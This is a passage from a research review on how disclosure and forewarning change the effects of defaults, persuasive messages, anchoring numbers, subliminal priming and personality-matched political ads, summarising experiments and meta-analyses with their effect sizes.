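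The researchers randomly gave people one of two forms, with preselected answers that favoured either comfort or prolonging life. Anyone who wanted a different answer had to tick it and add their initials. Loewenstein and colleagues noted in a 2014 presentation of the study that the default answer also came first in each list.

Some people in each group read a notice before they started. The notice explained what defaults are, that the study was about defaults, and how to change an answer. It also listed the two versions of the form that participants could get, one with comfort already selected and one with prolonging life already selected. The other people in each group read the same notice, reworded in the past tense, after they had finished. Everybody then completed the form again with nothing filled in. The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

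| | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no notice yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, notice beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, notice after the first form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, notice before the first form | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

No group filled in a first form without defaults, so we have to measure the defaults' effect by the gap between the two. With advance notice, this gap was 9.5 points instead of 16.7, so 0.57 of the effect remained. If we count choices to prolong life instead, the gap fell from 17.4 points to 11.0, which leaves 0.63. Somewhat more than half of the effect therefore remained, but this is a rough estimate. After advance notice, choices for all five treatments still leaned towards the default, but the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis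 and for the average of the five.

The defaults did not affect people's choice of overall goal, so this choice could not show whether disclosure removes a default's effect. Between 78% and 82% of people chose comfort on the first form, whichever default they had and whether or not they had read the notice. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants already had firm views. In an earlier study of real advance directives, defaults had a large effect on the overall goal.

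The notice also seems to have made people more willing to decide. Those who read it left the decision to somebody else in 21% to 22% of answers, compared with about 28% for those who had not. People who read the notice chose comfort more often under both defaults, but the increase was much larger under the life-prolonging one. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from people thinking harder about death and dialysis rather than from a wish to resist the default.

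People who learned about the default afterwards could revise their choices on a second form with no answers filled in. Their gap shrank from 16.7 points to 11.0, or 66% of its original size. Everyone who completed the second form had read the notice, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the notice and how much from removing the default. Still, the result shows that a default can keep influencing people after it has been removed and they know about it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have changed how people thought about the treatments, or that people may not have bothered to reconsider or may have wanted to be consistent.

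### Landlords and whipped cream

*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments with blunter wording than the notice in the end-of-life study, which did not say that anyone wanted people to choose a particular answer. In one, 363 students imagined joining a social network and made 20 choices about which information to share with whom. The network shared either everything or nothing unless they changed the settings. Where it shared everything, the notice disclosed both the tactic and the intent. It said that people are more likely to agree to a request in this format and that the network had chosen it to "nudge" them towards sharing. Students shared an average of 6.41 items when sharing was the default and 4.81 when it was not, and the notice made no detectable difference to this gap.

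Defaults also kept their effect after disclosure when the choices had real, if small, consequences. The researchers offered 429 online workers up to ten extra surveys at two cents each. Workers completed an average of 9.56 surveys when all of them were included by default and 7.03 when they had to add the extra ones, and disclosure again had no detectable effect on the gap. At a university, 210 people got free hot chocolate, with or without whipped cream by default. When no sign explained the default, 100% took cream if it was included and 6% if it was not. When a sign explained the default and the reason for it, 90% and 2% did. The gap narrowed from 94 points to 88, a surviving share of 0.94.

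To check whether people had just ignored the notices, Steffel and colleagues asked 779 adults to imagine renting a flat with 14 optional upgrades, each of which added a little to the rent. The upgrades were either energy-saving or luxurious. People chose 8.76 upgrades when the rent already included them and 4.49 when it did not. Disclosure did not change this difference, but it reduced the number of luxury upgrades people chose from 6.12 to 4.88, whether or not the upgrades were the default. If the experimenters had tested only the version with upgrades included, they could easily have mistaken this drop for a weakening of the default.

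In another experiment, the landlord told 817 adults that he wanted them to take energy-saving upgrades either because he wanted to help the environment or because he wanted a tax break and some extra money. People took fewer upgrades when he wanted the tax break (7.85 compared with 8.91), but the default was no less effective. Explaining the default before people chose, rather than afterwards, also made no detectable difference to its effect. People who heard the explanation before choosing rated the landlord's conduct as more ethical (4.98 out of 7 compared with 4.42) and were more willing to deal with him again.

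Steffel and colleagues pooled the experiments described so far, except the hot chocolate experiment, which they left out because so few people departed from the default. The default's effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives a share of 1.11, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Notices that add an influence of their own

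*Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) separately tested two pieces of information that the landlord's notice had combined. People in a laboratory could give part of their €10 fee to a fund that buys and retires carbon emission permits, which leaves fewer for industry to use. One group saw a default contribution of €8 with no explanation. Other groups also read that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to raise contributions to climate protection, or both. Michaelsen (2024) points out in *Transparency and nudging*, a critical review of the experiments, that €8 is a larger sacrifice than most such studies ask for. The main comparisons involved between 210 and 333 people.

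Contributions were higher with the default than without one, whichever notice people read, and the notices made no significant difference. There was also no evidence that the notices made people angry or made the default feel like a threat to their freedom. In an earlier draft, however, Bruns and colleagues called the findings on telling people about the default's influence "somewhat inconclusive".

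A team led by the psychologist Yavor Paunov has repeatedly found that disclosure makes defaults more effective. In the three experiments in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, by Paunov, Wänke and Vogel, more people kept the default when a notice told them that there was one, what it was for and how defaults generally affect people. The three researchers then tested the components of the notice separately in *Ethical defaults* (2019). They asked 311 members of an online panel to choose the length of a study to take part in. The pay covered five minutes whatever they chose, so any extra time was unpaid. The page preselected five to seven minutes for everyone except a free-choice group.

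The researchers had 265 participants left after excluding those who failed questions about what they had read. The five-to-seven-minute option was chosen by 22.2% of people when nothing was preselected and 49.1% when it was preselected without a notice. The rate was 60.4% with a notice explaining how defaults affect behaviour, 83.6% with one stating what the researchers wanted people to choose, and 85.4% with one giving the purpose. The surviving share, which is the default's effect with a notice divided by its effect without one, is about 1.4 for the first notice and about 2.3 for each of the other two. The difference between 60.4% and 49.1% is not statistically significant.

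At most, all of a default's effect can survive disclosure, so the notices must have added an influence of their own. The experiment had no group that read the notice with nothing preselected. If 60% of such a group had chosen the five-to-seven-minute option, the default would have added 25 points on top of the notice about its purpose, compared with 27 points without any notice, and the surviving share would be 0.94 instead of 2.3. Michaelsen describes a 2020 follow-up by the same team in which a disclosure message alone changed behaviour at least as much as the default alone. Paunov's dissertation, *Transparent defaulting*, reports that the two together work better than either alone.

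Some notices in this literature also ask for a favour. Michaelsen quotes one that told people that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Members of online panels depend on researchers to approve their work and sometimes to pay them, so those who read this and accept a few minutes of unpaid work may just be trying to please the researchers. Their response is not a reliable guide to how people would respond to a notice on a pension form.

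Most notices that people see online, such as those about cookies and other data collection, are there because the law requires them. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) imitated such notices in two further studies of unpaid research time, reported in *Transparent by choice*. All participants read a text about data protection and had a study length of 11 to 13 minutes preselected, while the pay covered 11. For some, the text also explained the purpose of the default and said that the law required the researchers to disclose it. Others read the same explanation but were told that the researchers had chosen to disclose it.

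In the first study, which had 198 participants, 60.7% kept the default when it was unexplained, 56.7% after the legally required disclosure and 94.3% after the voluntary one. But the voluntary notice was in large type with a bright frame, and 89% of its readers could afterwards identify the purpose of the default, compared with 42% of those given the legal version. In the second study, which gave both notices equal prominence, 44.4% kept the default with no explanation, 52.5% with the legal version and 71.4% with the voluntary one. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the difference between 44.4% and 52.5% could easily be chance.

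The legal wording removed most of the boost, but it did not make the default less effective than it was without disclosure. Paunov and colleagues doubt that the boost would carry over to real cookie notices. Most Europeans know that the law requires these notices, even when a banner opens with "We care about your privacy". An experiment meant to predict how people will respond to a compulsory notice, including a compulsory AI label, should therefore word the notice as compulsory.

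### What the pooled results support

Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, counted the results in the literature to that point. Disclosure made a nudge more effective in 33 cases, had no effect in 52 and made it less effective in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, and "no effect" can mean just that a study was too small to detect one.

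The 2025 meta-analysis, which weights studies by their precision, covers 117 effects and 15,855 people. Of these effects, 55 are on behaviour and the rest are on what people thought, felt or intended. Transparent nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones by 0.12 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval that only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on the other outcomes. An earlier version of the analysis, by Paunov and co-authors, covered 19 studies and found no difference between transparent and covert nudges.

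The result also depends on how one corrects for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily. Bruns and colleagues tried several corrections. One was the precision-effect test, or PET. Small, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects when null results go unpublished, so PET fits a line relating each effect to its standard error and estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The estimate was −0.09, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.08. A selection model, which estimates how much a result's chance of publication depends on its statistical significance, gave 0.40, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.63.

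With one correction, the estimated effect of disclosure on a nudge is zero or slightly negative. With the other, a selection model, disclosure helps more than three times as much as in the uncorrected average. Selection models usually lower an estimate, but this one raised it because its fit implied that significant results were missing from the literature. Journals are unlikely to suppress significant results, so the model probably works poorly on a mixture of many null results and a few very large ones.

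Several subsets of the data cast further doubt on the gain. In studies that included a group with no nudge, transparent and covert nudges did not differ significantly in how much they changed behaviour. The 14 behavioural effects from preregistered studies average only 0.04. The average is 0.05 or less for health, the environment and helping others, but 0.23 for the category "other". Bruns and colleagues note that this category includes several studies whose notices explicitly asked people to help the researchers. Those requests probably account for much of the overall gain.

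The evidence is also narrow. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, or 88%. The meta-analysts count only two effects from the field, both on food choices and averaging 0.02, and the hot-chocolate stall is apparently not one of them. Stakes are mostly low or imaginary, and a few research teams produced much of the evidence. There are also exceptions to the general pattern. Michaelsen cites an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another experiment, people were less willing to follow others in choosing a risky lottery after a notice explained that nudge.

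Many people also do not take in the notice. In several studies Michaelsen reviews, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of people noticed the preselected option when nobody pointed it out, and nearly 60% did when a notice mentioned it. Suppose a default worked only on people who had not noticed it. At those rates, it would work on 67% of people without the notice and 40% with it, a surviving share of 0.6. A default that had no effect on people who noticed it could therefore appear to keep most of its effect after disclosure, and the 0.57 from the end-of-life forms does not rule this out.

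Other results do count against it. In the experiment with green and luxury upgrades, 95% of people correctly said which upgrades were the default, and the default still affected choices. Michaelsen also cites a few studies in which people who had understood the notice behaved much like everyone else.

The literature supports the conclusion that disclosure rarely eliminates the effect of a default, but it does not show that disclosure leaves the effect undiminished. The lower end of the PET interval, −0.27, would be a meaningful reduction, but it would still leave about three quarters of an effect as large as the 1.16 standard deviations found by Steffel and colleagues.

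### Why a default still works when people know about it

One explanation is inertia. Changing a default takes effort, and a notice doesn't reduce that effort. In the end-of-life study, people who wanted to change a default had to tick another answer and initial it for each treatment. But the effort of filling in the form cannot be the whole explanation, because an 11-point gap remained on the second form, where everyone had to answer every question afresh and changing an answer took no more ticking than repeating it. People may still have repeated their earlier answers to avoid thinking again.

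Steffel and colleagues favour another explanation, that a default becomes the reference point for the decision. People look for reasons to keep what they have before they look for reasons to change, and the reasons they think of first carry more weight. Someone whose flat comes with a brushed-steel dishwasher thinks about losing it, while someone whose flat comes with an ordinary one thinks about the extra rent for the steel one. Knowing this doesn't tell people how to correct for it. The researchers compare the effect to a visual illusion, which persists after someone explains it.

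An experiment with 690 adults tested whether writing down reasons would weaken the default's effect. Everyone read a notice about the default, and some also wrote a brief note on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. People who wrote no notes chose 4.39 more upgrades when upgrades were the default than when they were not, compared with 2.38 more among those who wrote notes. In a follow-up, simply requiring people to consider their preferences for at least a minute made no difference. In a last experiment, people who wrote their reasons before choosing gave somewhat more balanced reasons than people who wrote them afterwards, and the default affected their choices less. The default therefore seems to keep its effect because some reasons don't come to mind, and neither a warning nor extra time prompts people to think of them.

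A default can also work as an implied recommendation. People often assume that whoever set the default thinks it is the best option, and a notice that gives its purpose makes the recommendation explicit. This explanation fits the rise from 49.1% to 85.4% in *Ethical defaults*, where people who found the stated argument stronger were also more likely to comply. It fits the landlord case less well, because advice from someone who wants a tax break should be less persuasive, yet his default worked just as well.

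In the end-of-life study, participants learned from the notice that others had received the opposite default, so they could no longer take either default as a sign of what doctors or researchers thought best. People who had not yet read the notice could still take the answers on their form as advice. Some of the drop in the default's effect, from 16.7 points to 9.5, may therefore come from the loss of that apparent advice rather than from resistance to the nudge. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that more of the effect would have remained if participants had been told that policymakers chose the default because they thought it best.

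All three mechanisms can produce the same surviving share, but they differ morally. Suppose an employer sets pension contributions at 8% of salary by default and tells staff that the default is meant to make them save more. Three employees keep the 8%. Ana would prefer 5%, but changing it means filling in a paper form and getting a signature from an office open only on Tuesdays. Ben has tried to think it over, but he can picture only the pension he would lose and never considers what he could do with the money now. Carla knows little about pensions and trusts the firm's adviser to have picked a sensible figure.

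The default keeps its effect after disclosure in all three cases, but for different reasons. Ana has run into an obstacle, and Ben is under an influence that he knows about but cannot correct. Only Carla is acting on something she would call a reason, and how good it is depends on whether the adviser is competent and honest. If the adviser earns a commission on every contribution, the employer left out of the notice the fact she most needed.

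A different change would help each of them, and an experimenter can use these changes to find out which mechanism is at work. If far fewer people keep the 8% once they can change it with one click, many had kept it because changing it took effort. If the number falls when people first write down reasons for both 5% and 8%, they had been starting from the default and not getting much further. If it falls when they learn about the commission, many had been treating the default as advice.

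## How does forewarning change the effect of ordinary arguments?

A notice may barely weaken a default and still remove much of the effect of a speech or an essay. In the standard experiment, students hear or read an argument for something they oppose, such as harder exams, and some are told beforehand that it is coming. Those students are usually less persuaded than the rest. But the warning makes them less persuaded by good arguments too, so it is hard to treat a loss of effect under disclosure as a sign of manipulation.

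Researchers have mostly used two kinds of warning. A topic-and-position warning tells people which position the message will support, for example that teenagers should not drive. A persuasive-intent warning tells them that the message is meant to change their minds, and may not name the subject. Intent disclosure, as defined earlier, combines the two.

### Three early experiments

McGuire and Papageorgis (1962), in *Effectiveness of Forewarning in Developing Resistance to Persuasion*, attacked health beliefs that students had probably never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Some students knew in advance that the study would test how easily they could be persuaded. Many also read an essay defending the belief before reading the attack. The warning made these essays more protective, perhaps because it gave students a reason to study them.

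The warning by itself had almost no measured effect. In *Forewarned and Forearmed*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled the forewarning experiments in two meta-analyses and estimated the effect for this comparison at −0.02 standard deviations, where a minus sign means less persuasion. The comparison included only 24 warned and 24 unwarned students, so the true effect could have been sizeable in either direction (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.55). Still, it makes sense that a warning would be of little use to people who have never had to defend a belief and have nothing to defend it with.

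In *Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence*, Freedman and Sears (1965) had high-school students listen to a talk against letting teenagers drive, a topic on which the students had plenty to say. Some learned the talk's topic and position just before it began, and others up to ten minutes earlier. The experiment became the standard evidence that a warning works better when people have time to use it, but the difference is small in Wood and Quinn's figures. Students with no time to prepare ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the speaker's view than students who heard no talk, compared with 0.09 for students warned earlier. Neither figure is reliably different from zero.

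Petty and Cacioppo (1977), in *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion*, told college students that an expert would argue for a policy the students disliked, and had them write down their thoughts in the minutes before the message. Many of the thoughts were objections. In the first experiment, the 80 warned students finished 0.74 standard deviations further from the expert's position than 40 students who had received neither a warning nor a message. In the second, the difference was 0.75, with 30 warned students and 15 in the comparison group. The warned students in both experiments were more opposed after hearing the expert than students who had heard nothing, so the surviving share was below zero.

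In the second experiment, another group wrote down their thoughts on the topic without being warned, and they resisted the message about as well as the warned students did. Thinking about the issue beforehand seems to have made people more resistant, whether a warning or a request to write prompted it. Since writing thoughts down strengthens resistance, these two experiments probably overstate the effect of a warning alone.

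### How much persuasion remains

Across 17 experiments that measured attitudes after the message, Wood and Quinn found that warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.48. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the warning would reduce persuasion by 9.5 points. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found an effect of about the same size.

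The message usually kept some of its effect. In seven experiments that included people who got neither warning nor message, the warned audience was 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who got neither. Adding the 0.38 that the warning removed gives an effect of about 0.59 without a warning, so about 36% of the effect survived (0.21/0.59). This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. The 0.21 is also less certain than the 0.38. When Wood and Quinn allowed the true effect to vary between experiments, its interval ran from −0.15 to 0.61.

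The share of a message's effect that remains after a warning is higher in some single experiments. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, warned students either ten minutes before a message or just before it. Wood and Quinn's effect sizes for this experiment imply that about 0.66 of the message's effect remained when the warning came just before it, and about 0.36 when the warning came ten minutes before. These shares are based on groups of 20 to 40 people.

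Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments done before 2000, most of which measured attitudes within minutes. The messages opposed what people already believed, so the experiments provide little evidence about warnings attached to messages that people are inclined to accept.

### Agreeing before the message arrives

The same warning can have the opposite effect before people hear the message. Wood and Quinn's other meta-analysis covers 20 experiments in which researchers measured people's attitudes after the warning but before the message. On average, people had moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position the message would argue for.

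People shifted most when they had reason to expect that they would be persuaded. The shift was 0.71 when the speaker was an expert, but −0.04 when the speaker was a peer. It was 0.88 when people learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive, but only 0.34 when the experimenter just called it persuasive. Wood and Quinn, following a 1965 proposal by McGuire and Millman, explain this as protection of self-image. People don't like to think of themselves as gullible, and if they have already adopted a view, they don't have to see themselves being talked into it.

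Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that people move to the middle of the scale to seem open-minded. If so, people should shift even when the warning gives only the topic, but three experiments that tested this found no significant shift. But wanting to make a good impression probably matters when people expect a conversation. In two experiments, people who were about to discuss an unimportant issue with an opponent moved by 0.87, compared with 0.29 when they expected to give their views privately.

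The shift is also short-lived. In seven experiments, researchers told warned people that the message had been cancelled, and the attitudes of warned and unwarned people then differed by only 0.08. In McGuire and Millman's experiment, warned people were 0.24 closer to the message than unwarned people before reading it, but the two groups did not differ after reading it.

This early movement can badly distort a before-and-after measure. In the earlier example, support is 50 without any influence, 62 after an undisclosed message and 56 after a disclosed one, so half of the effect remains. Suppose the notice itself moves people from 50 to 54 before the message starts. Researchers who take their "before" measurement after showing the notice will record a rise from 54 to 56, and will calculate that only 2/12, or 0.17, of the effect remains. If people care about the topic, the notice may instead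 push them away from the message, say to 46. The researchers will then record a rise of 10 points, from 46 to 56, and calculate a share of 0.83.

Measuring attitudes before the notice avoids this error and gives 0.5 in both cases, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 6 points came from the arguments and how much people conceded in advance. A group that sees the notice but gets no message can help separate the two, provided its members still expect the message when they answer. If they know that no message is coming, most of the concession will have disappeared.

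### Why warned people resist

The early agreement seems to require little thought. In two experiments, people given a distracting task after the warning still moved towards the message, by 0.60. Most of the evidence suggests, however, that people resist after the message by arguing back.

If people need to think up objections to resist a message, keeping them busy should remove the warning's protection, and it does. In three experiments that distracted people between the warning and the message, Wood and Quinn found no significant resistance. The contrast was largest in two 1992 experiments by Chen and colleagues. In each, warned students were less persuaded than unwarned students by about 1.5 standard deviations, but the warning made no significant difference when students had to do another task first. Romero, Agnew and Insko report in *The Cognitive Mediation Hypothesis Revisited* (1996)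 that a warning protected people less when something interfered with their ability or motivation to counterargue.

People's motivation to resist an argument depends largely on whether the topic affects them. Six experiments compared topics of high and low personal importance, mostly by telling students that a university policy would start either soon or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the issue was important to people and by 0.01 when it was not. A warning can therefore fail to reduce an influence because the audience doesn't care enough to resist it. Extra time before the message also helps only when the topic matters to the audience. In three experiments on such topics, a delay of two to ten minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations, whereas delay made no clear difference across the whole literature.

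Reactance is harder to confirm. It is a response to threatened freedom, so it should be strongest when people learn that someone means to change their minds. But the pooled loss differed negligibly between warnings of intent alone (0.45), warnings of topic and position (0.42), and warnings of all three (0.39).

The best evidence that reactance is a separate process from counterarguing comes from Hass and Grady, who compared the warnings within one experiment. A warning of intent reduced persuasion with or without a delay before the message, but a warning of topic and position reduced it only with a delay. Presumably, people need time to prepare arguments against a particular proposal but can immediately resent an attempt to persuade them. However, a warning of intent may just lead them to argue harder once the message starts. Few of the experiments measured motives directly, so counterarguing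 has much better support than reactance, which may contribute by giving people a reason to counterargue.

### Inoculation and general distrust

Inoculation combines a warning with material for arguing back. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) starts from the premise that arguments for a belief do little to protect it if people never hear the arguments against it. The alternative is to show them a weak version of the attack together with a rebuttal, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) trace the method to a 1961 experiment in which people who had seen weakened counterarguments were less affected by a strong attack later.

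*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled 54 tests. Inoculated people resisted a later attack on their belief 0.43 standard deviations better than people with no preparation, and 0.22 better than people who had read only supporting arguments. The protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately, but seemed to fade after two weeks. According to the theory, the warning works by making people feel that their belief is under threat, but Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened.

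Inoculation is a flawed publicity test because it discloses an influence and also supplies evidence against the message. Learning about the subject may itself make people change their minds less. A surviving share calculated from such an experiment would therefore combine the effect of knowing about the influence with the effect of hearing the other side.

Newer versions avoid some of this by teaching people about techniques, such as emotional language or false dilemmas, instead of rebutting particular claims. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, from a British centre for research on security threats, describes the approach as a warning of manipulation plus the arguments and mental tools to resist it. Researchers have delivered it through short videos and through games in which players produce fake news. Participants usually identify more misinformation afterwards.

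That result has two possible explanations, as the psychologist Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation*. People may have become better at telling good information from bad, or they may have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose someone looks at ten false headlines and ten true ones, and at first calls six of the false ones and two of the true ones misinformation. After training, she correctly identifies eight of the false ones. If she still rejects only two true headlines, she has become better at telling them apart. If she now rejects four, the gap between the two rates is still 40 percentage points, and she wrongly rejects one more true headline for each additional false one she catches.

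In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments run by the games' developers. They found that players had not become better at distinguishing true news from false, but were more inclined to call any item false. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, covering 33 inoculation experiments and about 37,000 people, found that discrimination did improve, without a general rise in suspicion. Prominent developers of the method co-wrote the meta-analysis, but it draws on far more data. Training can probably improve discrimination, though a higher rate of detected misinformation alone does not show that it has.

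Whether a warning helps listeners tell honest persuasion from manipulation depends on its content. Someone who has learned to recognise a false dilemma can pick out the messages that contain one. But a warning that a speaker wants to change people's minds applies equally to an honest campaigner and a con artist, so it gives listeners a reason for caution without helping them tell the two apart.

### What happens to good arguments

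In 1979, Petty and Cacioppo tested how a warning of persuasive intent changes the effect of strong arguments. Students heard a recording that made a compelling case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed it came from a journalism class, while others learned that its makers had designed it to persuade students like them. The exam would start either soon enough to affect them or long after they had left. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.32 standard deviations when the students might have to take the exam, and by 0.17, which could easily be chance, when they would not. The larger figure comes from comparing two groups of only about 20 students each. All the students heard the same arguments, so argument quality cannot explain why the warning reduced persuasion so much more when the exam might affect them.

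In their later theory of persuasion, Petty and Cacioppo distinguish objective from biased thinking about a message. People who think objectively become more aware of the strengths of good arguments and the flaws in bad ones, while people who think in a biased way mainly look for thoughts on one side. *Biased Elaboration* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) lists forewarning among the things that make thinking more biased. This is a problem for a publicity test that treats lost influence as evidence of manipulation, because the test relies on warnings to produce objective thinking.

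The pooled data offer some support for their view. If warnings mainly made people more discerning, strong arguments should lose less of their persuasiveness than weak ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference between the two, but with only 17 experiments, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

A defender of the test could fairly reply that warned listeners are often right to be less persuaded. The messages in these experiments gave one side of the case, and someone who knows that an advocate chose the evidence should allow for what the advocate left out. But this doesn't make the loss of persuasion a measure of manipulation, because listeners should make a similar allowance for a barrister's closing speech even if every sentence in it is accurate and relevant.

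Suppose a chatbot moves voters 12 points by citing accurate hospital waiting times. If 36% of the effect remained after a warning, as in the rough calculation from the pooled experiments, forewarned voters would move about 4 points. An analyst who attributed the 8-point loss to manipulation would be treating accurate statistics as manipulative. To be evidence of manipulation, the loss would at least have to be larger than the loss the same warning causes for an honest argument on the same topic, among people who care about it equally.

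## Which influences persist because a warning gives people no way to correct for them?

People who know a speech is coming can resist it by thinking of objections. That is harder when the influence is a number they happen to have seen, or a sentence that software offers to finish for them. An arbitrary number contains no claim to dispute. To correct for it, people have to estimate how far it shifted their judgment and adjust back by that amount, and a warning seldom gives them the information they need to do this.

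### What correction requires

To correct a bias, people must be aware that it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their responses to do so. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out these requirements in 1994, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates them.

Suppose a manager interviews an applicant who went to her old school, and suspects that she likes him more for it. She wants to be fair, and she knows that the bias runs in his favour. But she has rated him 8 out of 10 and can't tell whether a stranger who gave the same answers would have got 7 or 7.5. If she takes off three points to be safe, she replaces a small bias for him with a larger one against him. Even people who know the size and direction of an influence and want to correct for it may be unable to control their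 response. For example, someone who knows that music makes a film scene frightening may be frightened anyway.

A warning usually makes people aware that something may influence them and sometimes indicates the direction of the influence, but almost never its size. This would explain why warnings have mixed results. In a passage that Econlib (2010) reproduces, Wilson and Brekke report that making people aware of a bias eliminated it in some studies, led them to adjust too little or too much in others, and made no difference in still others.

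Their example of adjusting too much is priming, in which something brings an idea to mind and the idea affects an unrelated judgment. People who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that kindness is on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. The surviving share is then negative, as it was for the students who flossed less when a manufacturers' association asked about flossing, although nobody has given the people rating the stranger a reason to be annoyed.

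### Warned about a number

Anchoring occurs when a number shifts a person's later estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. Wilson and colleagues asked 408 psychology students, who all said they knew little about the subject, how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most students first copied down an "ID number" and judged whether the number of doctors was higher or lower than that number. Students who got no ID number guessed 219 on average.

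Seven groups also got a warning. In the vaguest version, students read that "a number in people's heads can influence their answers to subsequent questions". Other versions added that large numbers push answers up, and the most specific identified the ID number as the likely influence. In every version, students were asked not to let this happen. Some students read the warning at the start, some after copying the number, some after making the comparison, and some only after giving an estimate, which they could then change.

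Every warned group still guessed significantly higher than 219. Three groups learned the true direction of the bias before they made the comparison, and they averaged 487, 501 and 539. The students who got the warning last had averaged 745 before they read it, then lowered their answers significantly, but not by enough. If we take 745 as the unwarned estimate, the share of the effect that survived in the other three groups is between (487 − 219) / (745 − 219) and (539 − 219) / (745 − 219), or about 0.5 to 0.6. This range is rough because the 745 comes from only about 45 students, and guesses varied so much that no two of the groups with an ID number differed significantly. But it suggests that the warnings, which Wilson and colleagues call unsuccessful, may have removed a good part of the effect.

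One group read a false warning that large numbers make people guess too low. These students averaged 641, significantly more than the three groups who had learned the true direction of the effect. They seem to have adjusted for whatever bias the warning described. Some may just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the answers were anonymous.

The warnings did little to convince students that the number had affected them personally. On a scale where 5 meant no effect, students who had seen a number rated its effect on their own answer at 5.23 on average and its effect on other people at 5.53. Those who reported no effect on themselves still guessed 365 on average, well above 219. Lack of effort did not explain the number's influence. In a separate experiment, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. The number influenced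 students just as much as before, but those competing for the prize on that question thought it had influenced them less than it had influenced other people.

Anchoring replicates well. FORRT's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication in a large 2014 project. The finding that warnings don't reduce anchoring has also replicated. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three replications with 657 people and found no evidence that forewarning changed the effect, even when people supplied the starting number themselves, for instance by thinking of nine months when asked how long some animal is pregnant. Earlier research had suggested that a warning helps when people supply their own number, but FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment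 Heuristic* records another replication that found evidence against this.

### Warned about something invisible

In *Warning: You are being primed!* (Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues, 2013), a warning reduced the effect of brand names flashed too quickly to see, although this influence ought to be even harder to correct for because people don't know which brand was shown. Jarrett (2013) describes the procedure in *Given a warning, we can shield ourselves from subliminal messages*. The researchers showed students (173 in the first study) the name of a soft drink, 7-Up or Nestea, for 17 milliseconds, or no brand, and then asked which of the two drinks they would choose. Thirsty students tended to pick the brand they had unknowingly seen, unless they had read beforehand that they would be exposed to a subliminal message and that such messages can affect behaviour.

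In a second study, the warning worked equally well whether it came before or after the brand name. Holding a long number in memory did not weaken students' resistance in the first study, whereas people who counted blinks in the flossing experiment had largely failed to resist. Verwijmeren and his colleagues think the warning made students more cautious about relying on the first thing that came to mind.

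If so, people can sometimes escape an influence without estimating its size, by ignoring the suspect impression and deciding on other grounds. A student choosing a drink can rely on knowing which one she likes, but a student guessing the number of doctors in the phone book has no other basis for an answer, which may be why warnings worked only for the drinks.

The result is shaky, however, because the priming effect may not be real, in which case the warning had nothing to remove. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* (Huestegge) reports two experiments. Some results hinted at an effect in the first, with 230 people, but there was none in the second, with 146 thirsty people. The choice of drink in the warning experiment was also hypothetical, and the warning was obviously related to it. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the anchoring studies.

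### Political ads matched to personality

Anchors and flashed brand names are laboratory curiosities, but advertisers already match messages to people's personalities. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested ads matched to people's openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas. The researchers recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. They took political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to predict whether each ad's text would appeal more to open or less open people. Each participant then rated 15 ads without pictures or advertisers' names. Five did not match the participant's personality. Ten did, and a popup covered five of those until the participant closed it.

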